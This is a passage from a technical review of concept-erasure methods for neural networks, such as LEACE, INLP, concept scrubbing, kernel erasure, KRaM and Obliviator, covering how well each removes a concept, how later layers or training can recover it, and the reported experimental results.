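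INLP may have done more damage than LEACE because it deleted unrelated information, or because it deleted nonlinear traces of the concept that LEACE leaves behind. To check for unrelated damage, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the true labels back to the erased vectors. After LEACE, accuracy rose to between 96% and 97% for all three concepts. After INLP, it rose to only 87.06% for dependencies, which suggests that INLP had deleted unrelated information in that case. For the 12 part-of-speech classes, accuracy returned to above 96% with either eraser, so the loss of nonlinear traces remains a possible explanation there.

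This also affects the layer-by-layer recovery results. An eraser that deletes a third of a vector removes some of the information later layers could use to rebuild the concept, so the same test with LEACE would probably show more recovery. Elazar and colleagues report no random control for the later probes either, so some of the lower accuracy after INLP could come from general damage to the network.

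*LEACE* repeated the word-prediction part of the test at single layers of BERT, with 18 part-of-speech classes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and changed accuracy only mildly before layer 8, with the largest drop at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and reduced accuracy most at layer 6. The paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. But the recovery results suggest another explanation, in which earlier layers also use part of speech and later layers restore it after an early erasure. Erasing the concept at one layer cannot distinguish these explanations.

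### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing addresses this problem by erasing the concept at every layer, which removes whatever returns in one layer before the next layer receives it. *LEACE* gives the following procedure.

1. Run a set of labelled texts through the network's embedding layer and collect the vector for each token.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their labels, and store the resulting eraser.
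3. Apply the eraser to the vectors.
4. Feed the erased vectors through the next layer, collect its outputs, and repeat from step 2 until the last layer.

On new text, each layer then uses its stored eraser.

A simpler method is to run the unedited network once, fit an eraser for each layer and switch them all on together, but this can fail because an erasure at one layer changes the vectors at the next. Suppose the first layer's vectors have two entries, u and v, and the two classes are equally common. In class 0, u is 0 and v is −1 or 1. In class 1, u is 2 and v is −3 or 3. The second layer outputs u and |v|.

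In the unedited network, the second layer's output is (0, 1) for class 0 and (2, 3) for class 1. An eraser fitted to these outputs deletes (1, 1), the direction along which they differ. At the first layer, LEACE sets u to 1 for every example and leaves v unchanged, because v has mean 0 in both classes. The second layer's outputs then become (1, 1) and (1, 3), which differ along (0, 1). The eraser fitted on the unedited network moves these outputs to (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 2.5), so a linear probe can still separate the classes perfectly. An eraser fitted to the changed outputs sends both to (1, 2).

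Even without earlier erasures, each layer needs its own eraser, because a concept's direction changes with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked concept directions through the layers in which transformers build them up. The average cosine similarity between a concept's directions in the first and last of these layers was 0.285, where 1 would mean no change.

Fitting in sequence requires a lot of storage or computation. Storing the vectors between layers took up to 500 GB in the experiments in *LEACE*. Recomputing them saves the space, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. INLP is unsuitable for scrubbing because its damage accumulates and the network ends up producing gibberish.

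In practice, each eraser acts on the input of a transformer block just after normalisation. The order matters because normalisation is nonlinear. Meta's LLaMA language models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose class 0 is always at (1, 0) and class 1 is at (1, 3) or (1, −3) equally often. Both classes have mean (1, 0), but after RMSNorm the first entry is 1.41 in class 0 and 0.45 in class 1. An eraser placed before RMSNorm would therefore let a linear signal into the block.

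In models such as LLaMA, however, an eraser placed after normalisation can leave the concept in the running sum h′ᵢ = hᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ, because the term hᵢ bypasses normalisation. The eraser changes what attention and the MLP receive, but not hᵢ itself. Each block's eraser therefore has to remove the concept again, and it may still be available to the network's final output step, which is not a block.

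Scrubbing also doesn't prevent the network from using the concept nonlinearly. Each MLP receives vectors with equal class means, but it can use any remaining nonlinear differences between the classes before the next eraser is applied.

### Scrubbing part of speech from language models

*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models. A software tagger labelled the tokens. For each model family, the experimenters used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to measure the loss. The comparison included SAL, which, unlike LEACE, does not adjust for correlations between the entries of a vector. As a control, the experimenters deleted random subspaces of the same dimension at every layer.

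The table gives the language modelling loss in bits per byte (lower is better). The last row is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
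| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

LEACE more than doubled the loss of every model, while random erasure barely changed it. The paper takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. Loss was higher after SAL than after LEACE, which the paper attributes to SAL damaging other useful features. It notes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

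The same concern applies to LEACE. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to tell common tokens from rare ones. Some of the drop in performance therefore probably occurs because the layers receive inputs unlike any in training, and the resulting errors build up over dozens of layers.

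The random control matches the number of deleted dimensions but not the size of the edit. A model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random subspace of a vector with thousands of entries usually contains little of that variation. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies LEACE to each of BERT's 12 layers and uses a stricter control, random erasure matched for energy. Its erasures passed 8 of 11 checks for whether they specifically affected the intended concept. The effect also depended on the layer. Erasing negation at layer 6 reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other layers raised accuracy.

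*LEACE* called for experiments on concepts much narrower than part of speech. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* includes some, such as phrases that modify an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat"). Its small transformer had seen such phrases in training only after direct objects, and translated 47.0% of the new sentences correctly. A subnetwork found by pruning translated 91.4% of them correctly. Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries or syntactic dependencies reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to nearly zero, except that it could still translate some sentences correctly after the removal of dependencies.

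The paper infers that the subnetwork also relies on a method that does not use syntax. But the MLPs could have used dependencies in nonlinear form.

### Redundant copies

Networks often store the same information more than once, which can make an intervention on a concept fail even when the network uses that concept. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vector that contains two identical copies of a sentence's syntactic structure. A probe may learn to use one copy while the later layers use the other. An edit guided by the probe then changes only the copy that the later layers don't use, so the output stays the same and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network does not use syntax.

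They tested for redundancy in the fourth layer of BERT by splitting each 768-entry vector into halves and estimating how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and 2.7 nats for the whole vector. If the halves had not overlapped or interacted, the whole vector would have contained 4.8 nats. The estimates come from a neural network that finds a lower bound on mutual information, so the overlap would look larger than it is if the network underestimated the information in the whole vector.

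To make probes use every copy, Tucker and colleagues applied dropout to the vectors while training the probes, since a probe can't rely on a copy that is often missing. They then edited vectors to change the probe's reading of ambiguous sentences, such as "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall", where the hidden verb is plural if the girl and the dog were both tall and singular if only the dog was. The edits changed BERT's choice of verb more when the probe used dropout. Earlier work had found no effect of syntax in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, but Tucker and colleagues found one using dropout probes. Dropout made the probes less accurate at reading syntax, so better accuracy doesn't explain this result.

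Two versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed no effect with any probe. These models might lack syntactic processing, but the tests were weak because the models gave the same answer to every prompt.

LEACE removes all linear copies of a concept in a vector at once, while INLP may need one round per copy. Later layers can still recover the concept from copies stored in nonlinear form, or through attention from copies at other token positions.

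### Compensation after ablation

Later layers can also make up for damage to a network without recovering an erased concept. The evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers replace the output of one component, such as an attention layer, with its output on unrelated text.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's top-ranked next token. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises that score with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the later layers can change in response to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage should spread.

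After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the same token. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so exposure to missing parts during training cannot explain the effect.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a toy network that computes y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u. The function f returns 0 when x = u and returns u otherwise. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves the output unchanged, because f also receives u directly. Similarly, ablating an attention layer leaves the rest of the running sum intact, so later layers can often repeat that layer's computation from the same information. Erasing a concept from the whole sum, however,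 removes the concept's linear form from what later layers receive.

A network can compensate for an ablated component without another component taking over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation alone.

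This happens because removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter. Normalisation divides by a factor proportional to its length, so it scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the factors before and after ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

If the original score is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The score therefore falls by only 0.21, less than half of the lost contribution, even though no later layer has computed anything new about the text.

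More recent studies examine how much of this compensation depends on the ablation method. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement value as a dose and distinguishes doses that keep a direction within its normal range from those that push it outside. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from a vision model with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. It finds that compensation depends on the block's content as well as the size of the disturbance.

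Compensation concerns the network's output, while recovery concerns what a probe can predict about the concept, and either can occur without the other. For example, normalisation can restore a token's score without restoring any information, and part of speech can become linearly readable again at one layer even if no later layer uses it. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers replace the missing features as well as the missing score.

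Comparing two erasures in the same network would connect the two questions. Suppose that erasing a concept at layer 3 barely changes the output, but a probe finds the concept again at layer 6. If also erasing it at layer 6 damages the output much more than a random edit of the same size, the network was probably using the recovered concept. If not, the layers after 6 either do not need the concept in linear form or have rebuilt it again.

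## Experiments with networks trained after erasure

The later layers in the preceding experiments had fixed weights, so they could restore a concept only through computations they had already learned for other purposes. Training after erasure removes that limit, because gradient descent changes the weights to use any surviving information about the concept that reduces the training loss.

The data with x = ±1 in class 0 and x = ±3 in class 1 show how this begins. Suppose the classes are equally common and a model that must predict the class starts by giving each a probability of ½. If its score is wx, the derivative of the log loss with respect to w at w = 0 is

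E[(½ − Z)x] = ¼(0 − 0) = 0,

so w stays at zero. If its score is v·ReLU(x), the derivative with respect to v at v = 0 is

E[(½ − Z)·ReLU(x)] = ¼(0.5 − 1.5) = −0.25,

so the first training step already increases v. A network with many randomly initialised units usually contains some whose averages differ between the classes, and training can build on them. Equal class means therefore don't stop a nonlinear network from learning the concept, but they may slow it down.

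### The order in which networks learn statistics

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers first rely on means and covariances and use higher-order statistics only later in training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training networks on ordinary images and, at many points during training, testing them on images edited to have the mean and covariance of a different class.

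To give airplanes the statistics of trucks, for example, they applied the map

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q,

where m_P and m_Q are the mean images of airplanes and trucks. They chose the matrix A so that the edited airplanes had the covariance of trucks and moved as little as possible, in average squared distance. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. A class with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 takes on mean 5 and standard deviation 3 if x becomes 5 + 3(x − 2). They then counted how often a network called the edited airplanes trucks. A trained network that ignored means and covariances would still call them airplanes, and so would choose "truck" much less often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

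ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The share of edited images it assigned to the target class peaked at over 40% after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps (128 images each), or between two and three passes through the data. With an edit that mainly changed the means, the peak came at about 512 steps. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to these edits and often chose the target class less than 10% of the time. Network size made little difference.

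Belrose and colleagues motivate this order with a Taylor expansion of the loss L around the mean input μ. In one dimension, the expected loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 · E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/6 · E[(x − μ)³] + …

The growing denominators shrink the higher-order terms, so the low-order statistics should matter most at first. Training can later enlarge the derivatives that multiply the higher moments. This argument is heuristic, but the same pattern appeared in language models. Early in training, the Pythia models reached their lowest loss on text generated from single-token frequencies before they did on text generated from token-pair frequencies.

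These networks were trained on unedited data, so any conclusion about training after erasure is an inference. LEACE removes the differences in means, which networks use first. A network trained on erased data might therefore perform poorly at first, but could later learn to use covariances and higher-order statistics. The delay may be short, since these networks began to use covariances soon after means. If the inference is right, a briefly trained probe could also miss information that a longer-trained network would find.

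### Training on erased images

Quirke and Belrose erased the class label from images and trained networks to predict it, so any network that succeeded had recovered the erased concept. They used MLPs, ConvNeXt V2, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and Swin V2 (a transformer for images). Their optimiser needs no fixed schedule, which let them train each network until it converged.

They measured difficulty by description length, the area under the curve that plots validation loss against the number of training examples. This area is low if a network learns well from few examples. The table gives averages over five random starts on CIFAR-10. ALF-QLEACE and QLEACE are the approximate and exact forms of quadratic erasure. The gradient-based method adjusts the pixels directly until the classes have nearly equal means and covariances, with a penalty for moving far from the original image.

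| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

With ten classes, LEACE removes at most nine of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, yet Quirke and Belrose report that it made learning harder for every architecture and dataset. In the table, the increase in description length ranges from 2% for ConvNeXt V2, which is within the variation between runs, to 19% for the MLP. These figures are for images with standardised pixel values, and standardising made the erased images easier for MLPs to learn. In their main experiments, the effect was roughly equal across architectures. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 units did not help, so lack of capacity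 does not explain the difficulty.

LEACE also raised the final loss, which counts against the idea that long training fully undoes linear erasure. The networks learned the classes, but even at convergence they did not make up for the missing class means. This may be partly because the deleted dimensions contained information that the rest of the image did not. The networks may also have had too few examples to learn the higher-order differences well.

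ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 at first had a higher loss on QLEACE images than on LEACE images. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss on QLEACE images fell sharply and ended up below that of networks trained on unedited images. Stopping after ten passes would have made QLEACE look like the stronger eraser. Some MLPs also reached a lower loss on QLEACE images from CIFARNet, a set of 200,000 larger photographs.

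Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring, meaning that the networks eventually learned to use the label information QLEACE had added. The timing fits the idea that networks use higher-order statistics later in training. But QLEACE had added much of the information they used, so the 16 passes don't indicate how quickly a network recovers a concept after LEACE.

ALF-QLEACE cannot backfire in this way because it adds no label information. It deletes more directions than LEACE, yet ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 had lower average description lengths with it. The extra deletion must therefore have made the remaining information easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose suspected that the deletion evens out the variance of the data, as standardising the pixels does, but their test was inconclusive.

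### Fine-tuning with an eraser in place

Fine-tuning a pretrained network with an eraser inside it can teach the layers after the eraser to use any information about the concept that remains. If the layers before the eraser also train, they can learn to encode the concept in a direction that it does not remove, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the distribution of vectors used to fit the eraser.

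In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image model DINOv2 to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 and trained the whole network.

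On new images, a refitted linear probe at layer 9 detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe reached an AUROC above 0.98. Linear detection recovered within two layers. The covariances for land and water backgrounds still had different orientations, which the next nonlinear layer could turn into a difference in means.

Fixed layers can also recover an erased concept, so this does not prove that training caused the recovery. However, Fel and colleagues conclude from a theoretical analysis that training strengthens such a covariance code when the eraser is refitted during training. When they erased the background at the last layer instead, the nonlinear probe also failed, which they interpret as real erasure.

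They demonstrated the other form of adaptation with a penalty instead of an eraser. The penalty discouraged the classifier from responding to changes along one background direction. When they kept that direction fixed, the network moved the background information to a different one. Re-estimating the direction every 50 training steps counteracted this, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. If the layers before a fixed linear eraser continue to train, they can also move the erased information to a different direction.

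Other studies found that linear removal during fine-tuning can be enough to change what a model learns. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method that projects out unwanted concept directions while a language model trains. A post of the same title reports that models trained this way learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. The method also made models less sensitive to misleading cues present in every training example. Casademunt (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports that the approach completely removed reliance on a spurious gender correlation in one task, but succeeded in only 10 of 16 versions of another. These results concern the models' behaviour, so a nonlinear probe might still have found the removed concepts.

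These results may differ from those of Quirke and Belrose because the tasks differ. Their networks could reduce the loss only by recovering the erased label, whereas a bird classifier can use the bird's appearance. Fel and colleagues found that in a linear model, a concept returns at a rate proportional to its correlation with the remaining task error. Once the network has learned another solution, that error is small, so there is little pressure to recover the concept. Linear erasure should therefore withstand training better when the task has another solution that is easy to learn. This is also an inference, because no study here varied the availability of another solution while keeping the eraser fixed.

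Fine-tuning can also revive a concept that the task does not need if the concept was erased by changing the network's weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge can re-emerge after fine-tuning on unrelated data. To find out why, it compares the direction of the weight changes during fine-tuning with the direction that would reverse the erasure. Fine-tuning cannot undo a LEACE map in this way, because the map is applied to the representations as a separate step that fine-tuning does not alter.

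### Retraining only the final layer

A linear final layer retrained to predict the erased concept cannot achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess. But a linear final layer retrained for another task with several labels can still reveal the concept.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that retraining after either of two projections gives the same predictions if the projections have the same kernel (the set of vectors sent to zero), even if they have different ranges (the spaces that contain their outputs). The result holds when the final layer uses its input only through a linear score and the training loss has a unique minimum and includes no regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

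In the two-dimensional example used to introduce LEACE, projecting out the line between the class means sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), while LEACE sends it to (x₂/2, x₂). Both maps have the kernel spanned by (1, 0). A final layer with weights (a, b) computes b·x₂ after the first map and (a/2 + b)·x₂ after LEACE. In both cases the layer can compute any multiple of x₂ and nothing else, so training finds the same best predictor.

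The general proof works in the same way. A projection gives two inputs the same output exactly when their difference lies in its kernel. If the two projections have the same kernel, they therefore merge the same inputs, and an invertible linear map F converts the first projection's outputs into the second's. Any weights θ on the first projection's outputs then give the same scores as the weights (F⁻¹)ᵀθ on the second's.

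This argument extends to nonlinear networks because a trainable first layer can absorb F. For a binary concept, LEACE and a projection along the difference between the class means therefore leave an MLP the same information to recover, although it may learn faster from one than the other.

The theorem does not cover every method that guarantees linear guardedness, although the paper's wording suggests in places that it does. An eraser can guard the concept while deleting more directions than necessary, as INLP often does. This enlarges the eraser's kernel and leaves the retrained layer with fewer possible predictors.

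Regularisation also breaks the equivalence. In the example, the score x₂ requires the weights (0, 1) after the plain projection, with a squared length of 1. After LEACE, the weights (0.4, 0.8) give the same score with a squared length of 0.8, so a penalty on squared weights shrinks this score less. In the paper's test of this effect on biographies, the differences between erasers became indistinguishable from zero after retraining with weaker and weaker penalties.

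The paper's own eraser, SPLICE, has the same kernel as LEACE but a range that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. In one experiment the task was to identify professors, and gender matched the task label for 90% of the training biographies. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance with the task label and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE kept all of it. SPLICE gave better results with regularised retraining. By the theorem, however, unregularised retraining would give the same predictions with all three erasers, so LEACE and SAL removed no more linear information than SPLICE did.

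If the old final layer stays in place, the range matters again. The table compares both procedures on all 28 occupations. The gender gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier recognised men's true occupations and how often it recognised women's.

| Eraser | Accuracy, old final layer | Accuracy, retrained | Gender gap, old final layer | Gender gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
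| None | 81.3% | 81.6% | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 81.5% | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 81.6% | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 81.6% | 12.4 | 13.3 |

SAL reduced accuracy by three points with the old final layer, and retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. After retraining, the three erasers performed about equally well, even though the training included regularisation.

LEACE narrowed the gender gap by only about two points with the old final layer, and retraining reversed roughly half of that improvement. One likely reason for the small change is that gender can remain linearly decodable within an occupation, so the final layer can still treat male and female surgeons differently.

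## Tests of erasers built to resist nonlinear recovery

Several groups have tried to build erasers that remove every trace of a concept, so that MLP probes, later layers and retrained classifiers can't recover it. Most of the newer methods are far better than LEACE at preventing MLPs from recovering a concept, but they often destroy more of the other information. The evidence that they work is mainly that the probes tested failed to recover the concept.

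### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a nonlinear pattern in x can be linear in a longer list of features. For example, a classifier that is linear in x and x² can separate ±1 from ±3. A kernel κ(x, y) is a similarity score that equals the dot product of two such feature vectors, Φ(x)ᵀΦ(y). For the features (x, x²), it is xy + x²y². Methods that need only dot products can use the kernel without listing the features, which matters for the RBF kernel because it has infinitely many.

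Their eraser uses RLACE to delete one direction from the feature vectors. To make this feasible, they approximated each feature vector with 1,024 numbers. Most applications need vectors in the original space, so they also trained an MLP to output a vector in that space for each word, with features close to the projected ones.

The test used GloVe embeddings of words in two classes, male-biased and female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy after erasure. The polynomial and RBF classifiers in the third and fourth columns always used different settings from the eraser.

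| Eraser's kernel | Classifier with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial classifier | RBF classifier | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

An MLP with a single hidden layer recovered gender equally well whichever kernel the eraser used, so the nonlinear kernels gave no more protection against this probe than the linear one. Even changing the settings within the polynomial family raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. The two results of 49% overstate the protection from nonlinear erasure, because the classifiers with the sigmoid kernel and the equal mix also scored 49% after linear erasure.

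Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that the failure to transfer occurs because linear erasure in a feature space guards only against classifiers that are linear in those features. For example, if x is ±1 in one class and ±3 in the other, the features (x, x²) have means (0, 1) and (0, 9). Deleting x² makes the means equal, but squaring the remaining feature, x, still recovers the class.

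Returning to the original space causes a further problem. Unless x = 0, no number has the projected feature vector (x, 0), so the MLP can only approximate it. In this example, the MLP is trained to output the f that minimizes (f − x)² + 2f⁴, which is ±0.5 for x = ±1 and about ±0.82 for x = ±3. A classifier with the eraser's own kernel can still separate these values, because f² is 0.25 in one class and about 0.67 in the other. Similar approximation errors may explain why the RBF and Laplace classifiers stayed well above chance against their own erasers.

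Erasure with the RBF kernel only slightly reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting occupations from BERT vectors, from 76.93% to 74.19%. But the eraser left gender 97% recoverable, and a small loss is easy to achieve when so much gender information remains.

### Erasers that aim for independence

He and colleagues use the term distributional erasure for methods that try to make the whole representation independent of the concept. Such methods can use kernels too, but they apply the eraser r before computing the features. For a binary concept with share p in class 1,

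Cov(Φ(r(X)), Z) = p(1 − p)(E[Φ(r(X)) | Z = 1] − E[Φ(r(X)) | Z = 0]).

This is the equation behind the equal-means theorem, applied to features of the erased vector instead of its entries. The RBF kernel has so many features that the two classes have equal means on all of them only if their distributions are identical. An eraser that brings this covariance to zero therefore prevents every probe from recovering the concept.

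The squared length of the difference in brackets is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared size of the covariance is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for a binary concept is a constant multiple of the squared MMD. Two recent erasers minimise these quantities, so they have the same objective for binary concepts. They differ mainly in which changes to a vector they allow.

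Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, allow only orthogonal projections. Their method, density matching, fixes the number of dimensions to keep and trains the projection to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the class distributions. A projection preserves the geometry within the dimensions it keeps, but it can remove a concept only by deleting directions. If the representation were a single number, equal to ±1 in one class and ±3 in the other, the projection would have to delete the whole representation to remove the concept.

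Obliviator, the eraser of Akbari and colleagues, applies a series of small MLPs. Each one learns to reduce the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output strongly dependent on the original vectors, and on the task labels if they are available. Between the MLPs, another step recombines the outputs so that the next MLP can preserve the useful information more easily. Unlike a projection, an MLP could map every value in the same example to its sign, which removes the class and keeps the sign.

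Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, take another route. Their method, KRaM, measures how much space a set of n vectors with d entries fills:

R(V) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²))·VVᵀ),

where the rows of V are the vectors and ε is the error allowed in encoding them. A network learns to spread out the members of each class while keeping the volume of the whole set roughly constant. If each class fills the same space as the whole set, the classes should overlap.

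This objective does not require the classes to have the same distribution. For a concept with separate classes, it depends only on the class sizes and the average of vvᵀ over the output vectors v in each class. KRaM places all its output vectors on a sphere. If one class covered the northern half evenly and the other the southern half, the objective would be as high as if both evenly covered the whole sphere, yet a linear classifier could separate them perfectly. Training may never produce this result, but only a test can rule it out.

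### Concept accuracy and task accuracy

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested KRaM on vectors for tweets. The concept to erase was whether a tweet used African-American or Standard American English, which serves as the dataset's label for race, and the task was to predict sentiment. They included FaRM, an earlier rate-distortion eraser, in the comparison and used an MLP from scikit-learn as the probe.

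| Eraser | Accuracy on dialect | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| RLACE | 82.1% | 75.5% |
| INLP | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| Kernel erasure | 80.1% | 75.0% |
| FaRM | 54.2% | 74.8% |
| KRaM | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| Random vectors | 50.5% | 50.8% |

The two rate-distortion methods brought the probe's accuracy close to chance and lowered sentiment accuracy by at most about three points. Erasure was much harder on the biographies. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from BERT vectors and trained MLPs, also from scikit-learn, to predict gender and the 28 occupations.

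| Eraser | Dimensions kept by density matching | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | – | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Density matching | 150 | 82.1% | 75.5% |
| LEACE, then density matching | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEACE, then density matching | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE, then density matching | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
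| LEACE, then density matching | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Majority guess | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEACE barely affected the MLP's accuracy on gender. Density matching had to delete more than 600 of the 768 dimensions to bring that accuracy within about two and a half points of the majority guess, and this lowered accuracy on occupation by 14.5 points. KRaM protected gender about as well but lowered accuracy on occupation by nearly 29 points.

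With 150 dimensions kept, running LEACE before density matching lowered gender accuracy from 82.1% to 55.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that strong linear signals were hard to remove through training, even though the MMD in theory also covers differences in means. The combination also keeps LEACE's guarantee, because projections are linear.

The ranking reversed when Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the methods on tweets. KRaM and FaRM each left 53.7% accuracy on dialect and 73.9% on sentiment, while LEACE followed by density matching had to go down to 15 dimensions to reach 57.2% and 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections when a concept has a nonlinear form.

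### Stronger probes

Both sets of results depend on scikit-learn MLPs, which Saillenfest and Lemberger trained for at most 20 passes through the data. An experiment by Akbari and colleagues suggests that such probes can miss much of the information left after erasure. They trained one large MLP to erase gender from the biographies in a single step. MLP probes then scored at chance, but an RBF SVM reached about 80%. After they reduced the dimension of the erased vectors, the MLP probes did about as well as the SVM, so the earlier failure had been a training problem.

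The main comparison therefore used the highest accuracy from three MLPs and an RBF SVM at seven settings. The earlier methods tested on BERT vectors included INLP, FaRM, KRaM and a kernel version of SAL. On two tweet datasets and the biographies, even the best of these left probe accuracy 8 to 14 points above that of guessing the majority class. Obliviator brought accuracy close to that baseline every time. Random forests and a deeper MLP recovered less than the main probes, and towards the end of the erasure the deeper MLP could not fit its training data.

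This is the best evidence so far that an eraser can defeat a varied set of nonlinear probes, but another of the researchers' measurements suggests that some information about gender remained in the biographies. After erasing gender from BERT vectors, they compared how often an occupation classifier assigned each occupation to men and to women. The difference averaged 0.0147 per occupation, down from 0.0204 before erasure. Over 28 occupations, the differences add up to about 0.41, which would let someone who saw only the predicted occupation guess gender with an accuracy of ½ + 0.41/4, or about 60%, averaged over men and women.

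If the erased vectors were independent of gender, the occupations predicted from them would be too. Either the probes missed some remaining gender information, or Akbari and colleagues measured this before erasure was complete. On one of the tweet datasets, the corresponding difference fell from 0.219 to 0.006, which is much closer to independence.

Most of Obliviator's computing time went into the final reduction in the probes' accuracy. Without task labels, it took about eight minutes to erase gender from the ordinary BERT vectors, and more than five of those minutes were needed to reduce accuracy from 60% to chance. When BERT had first been fine-tuned on occupations and the eraser used the occupation labels, erasure took 98 minutes, including 93 to reduce accuracy from 63% to chance.

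### The limit on task accuracy

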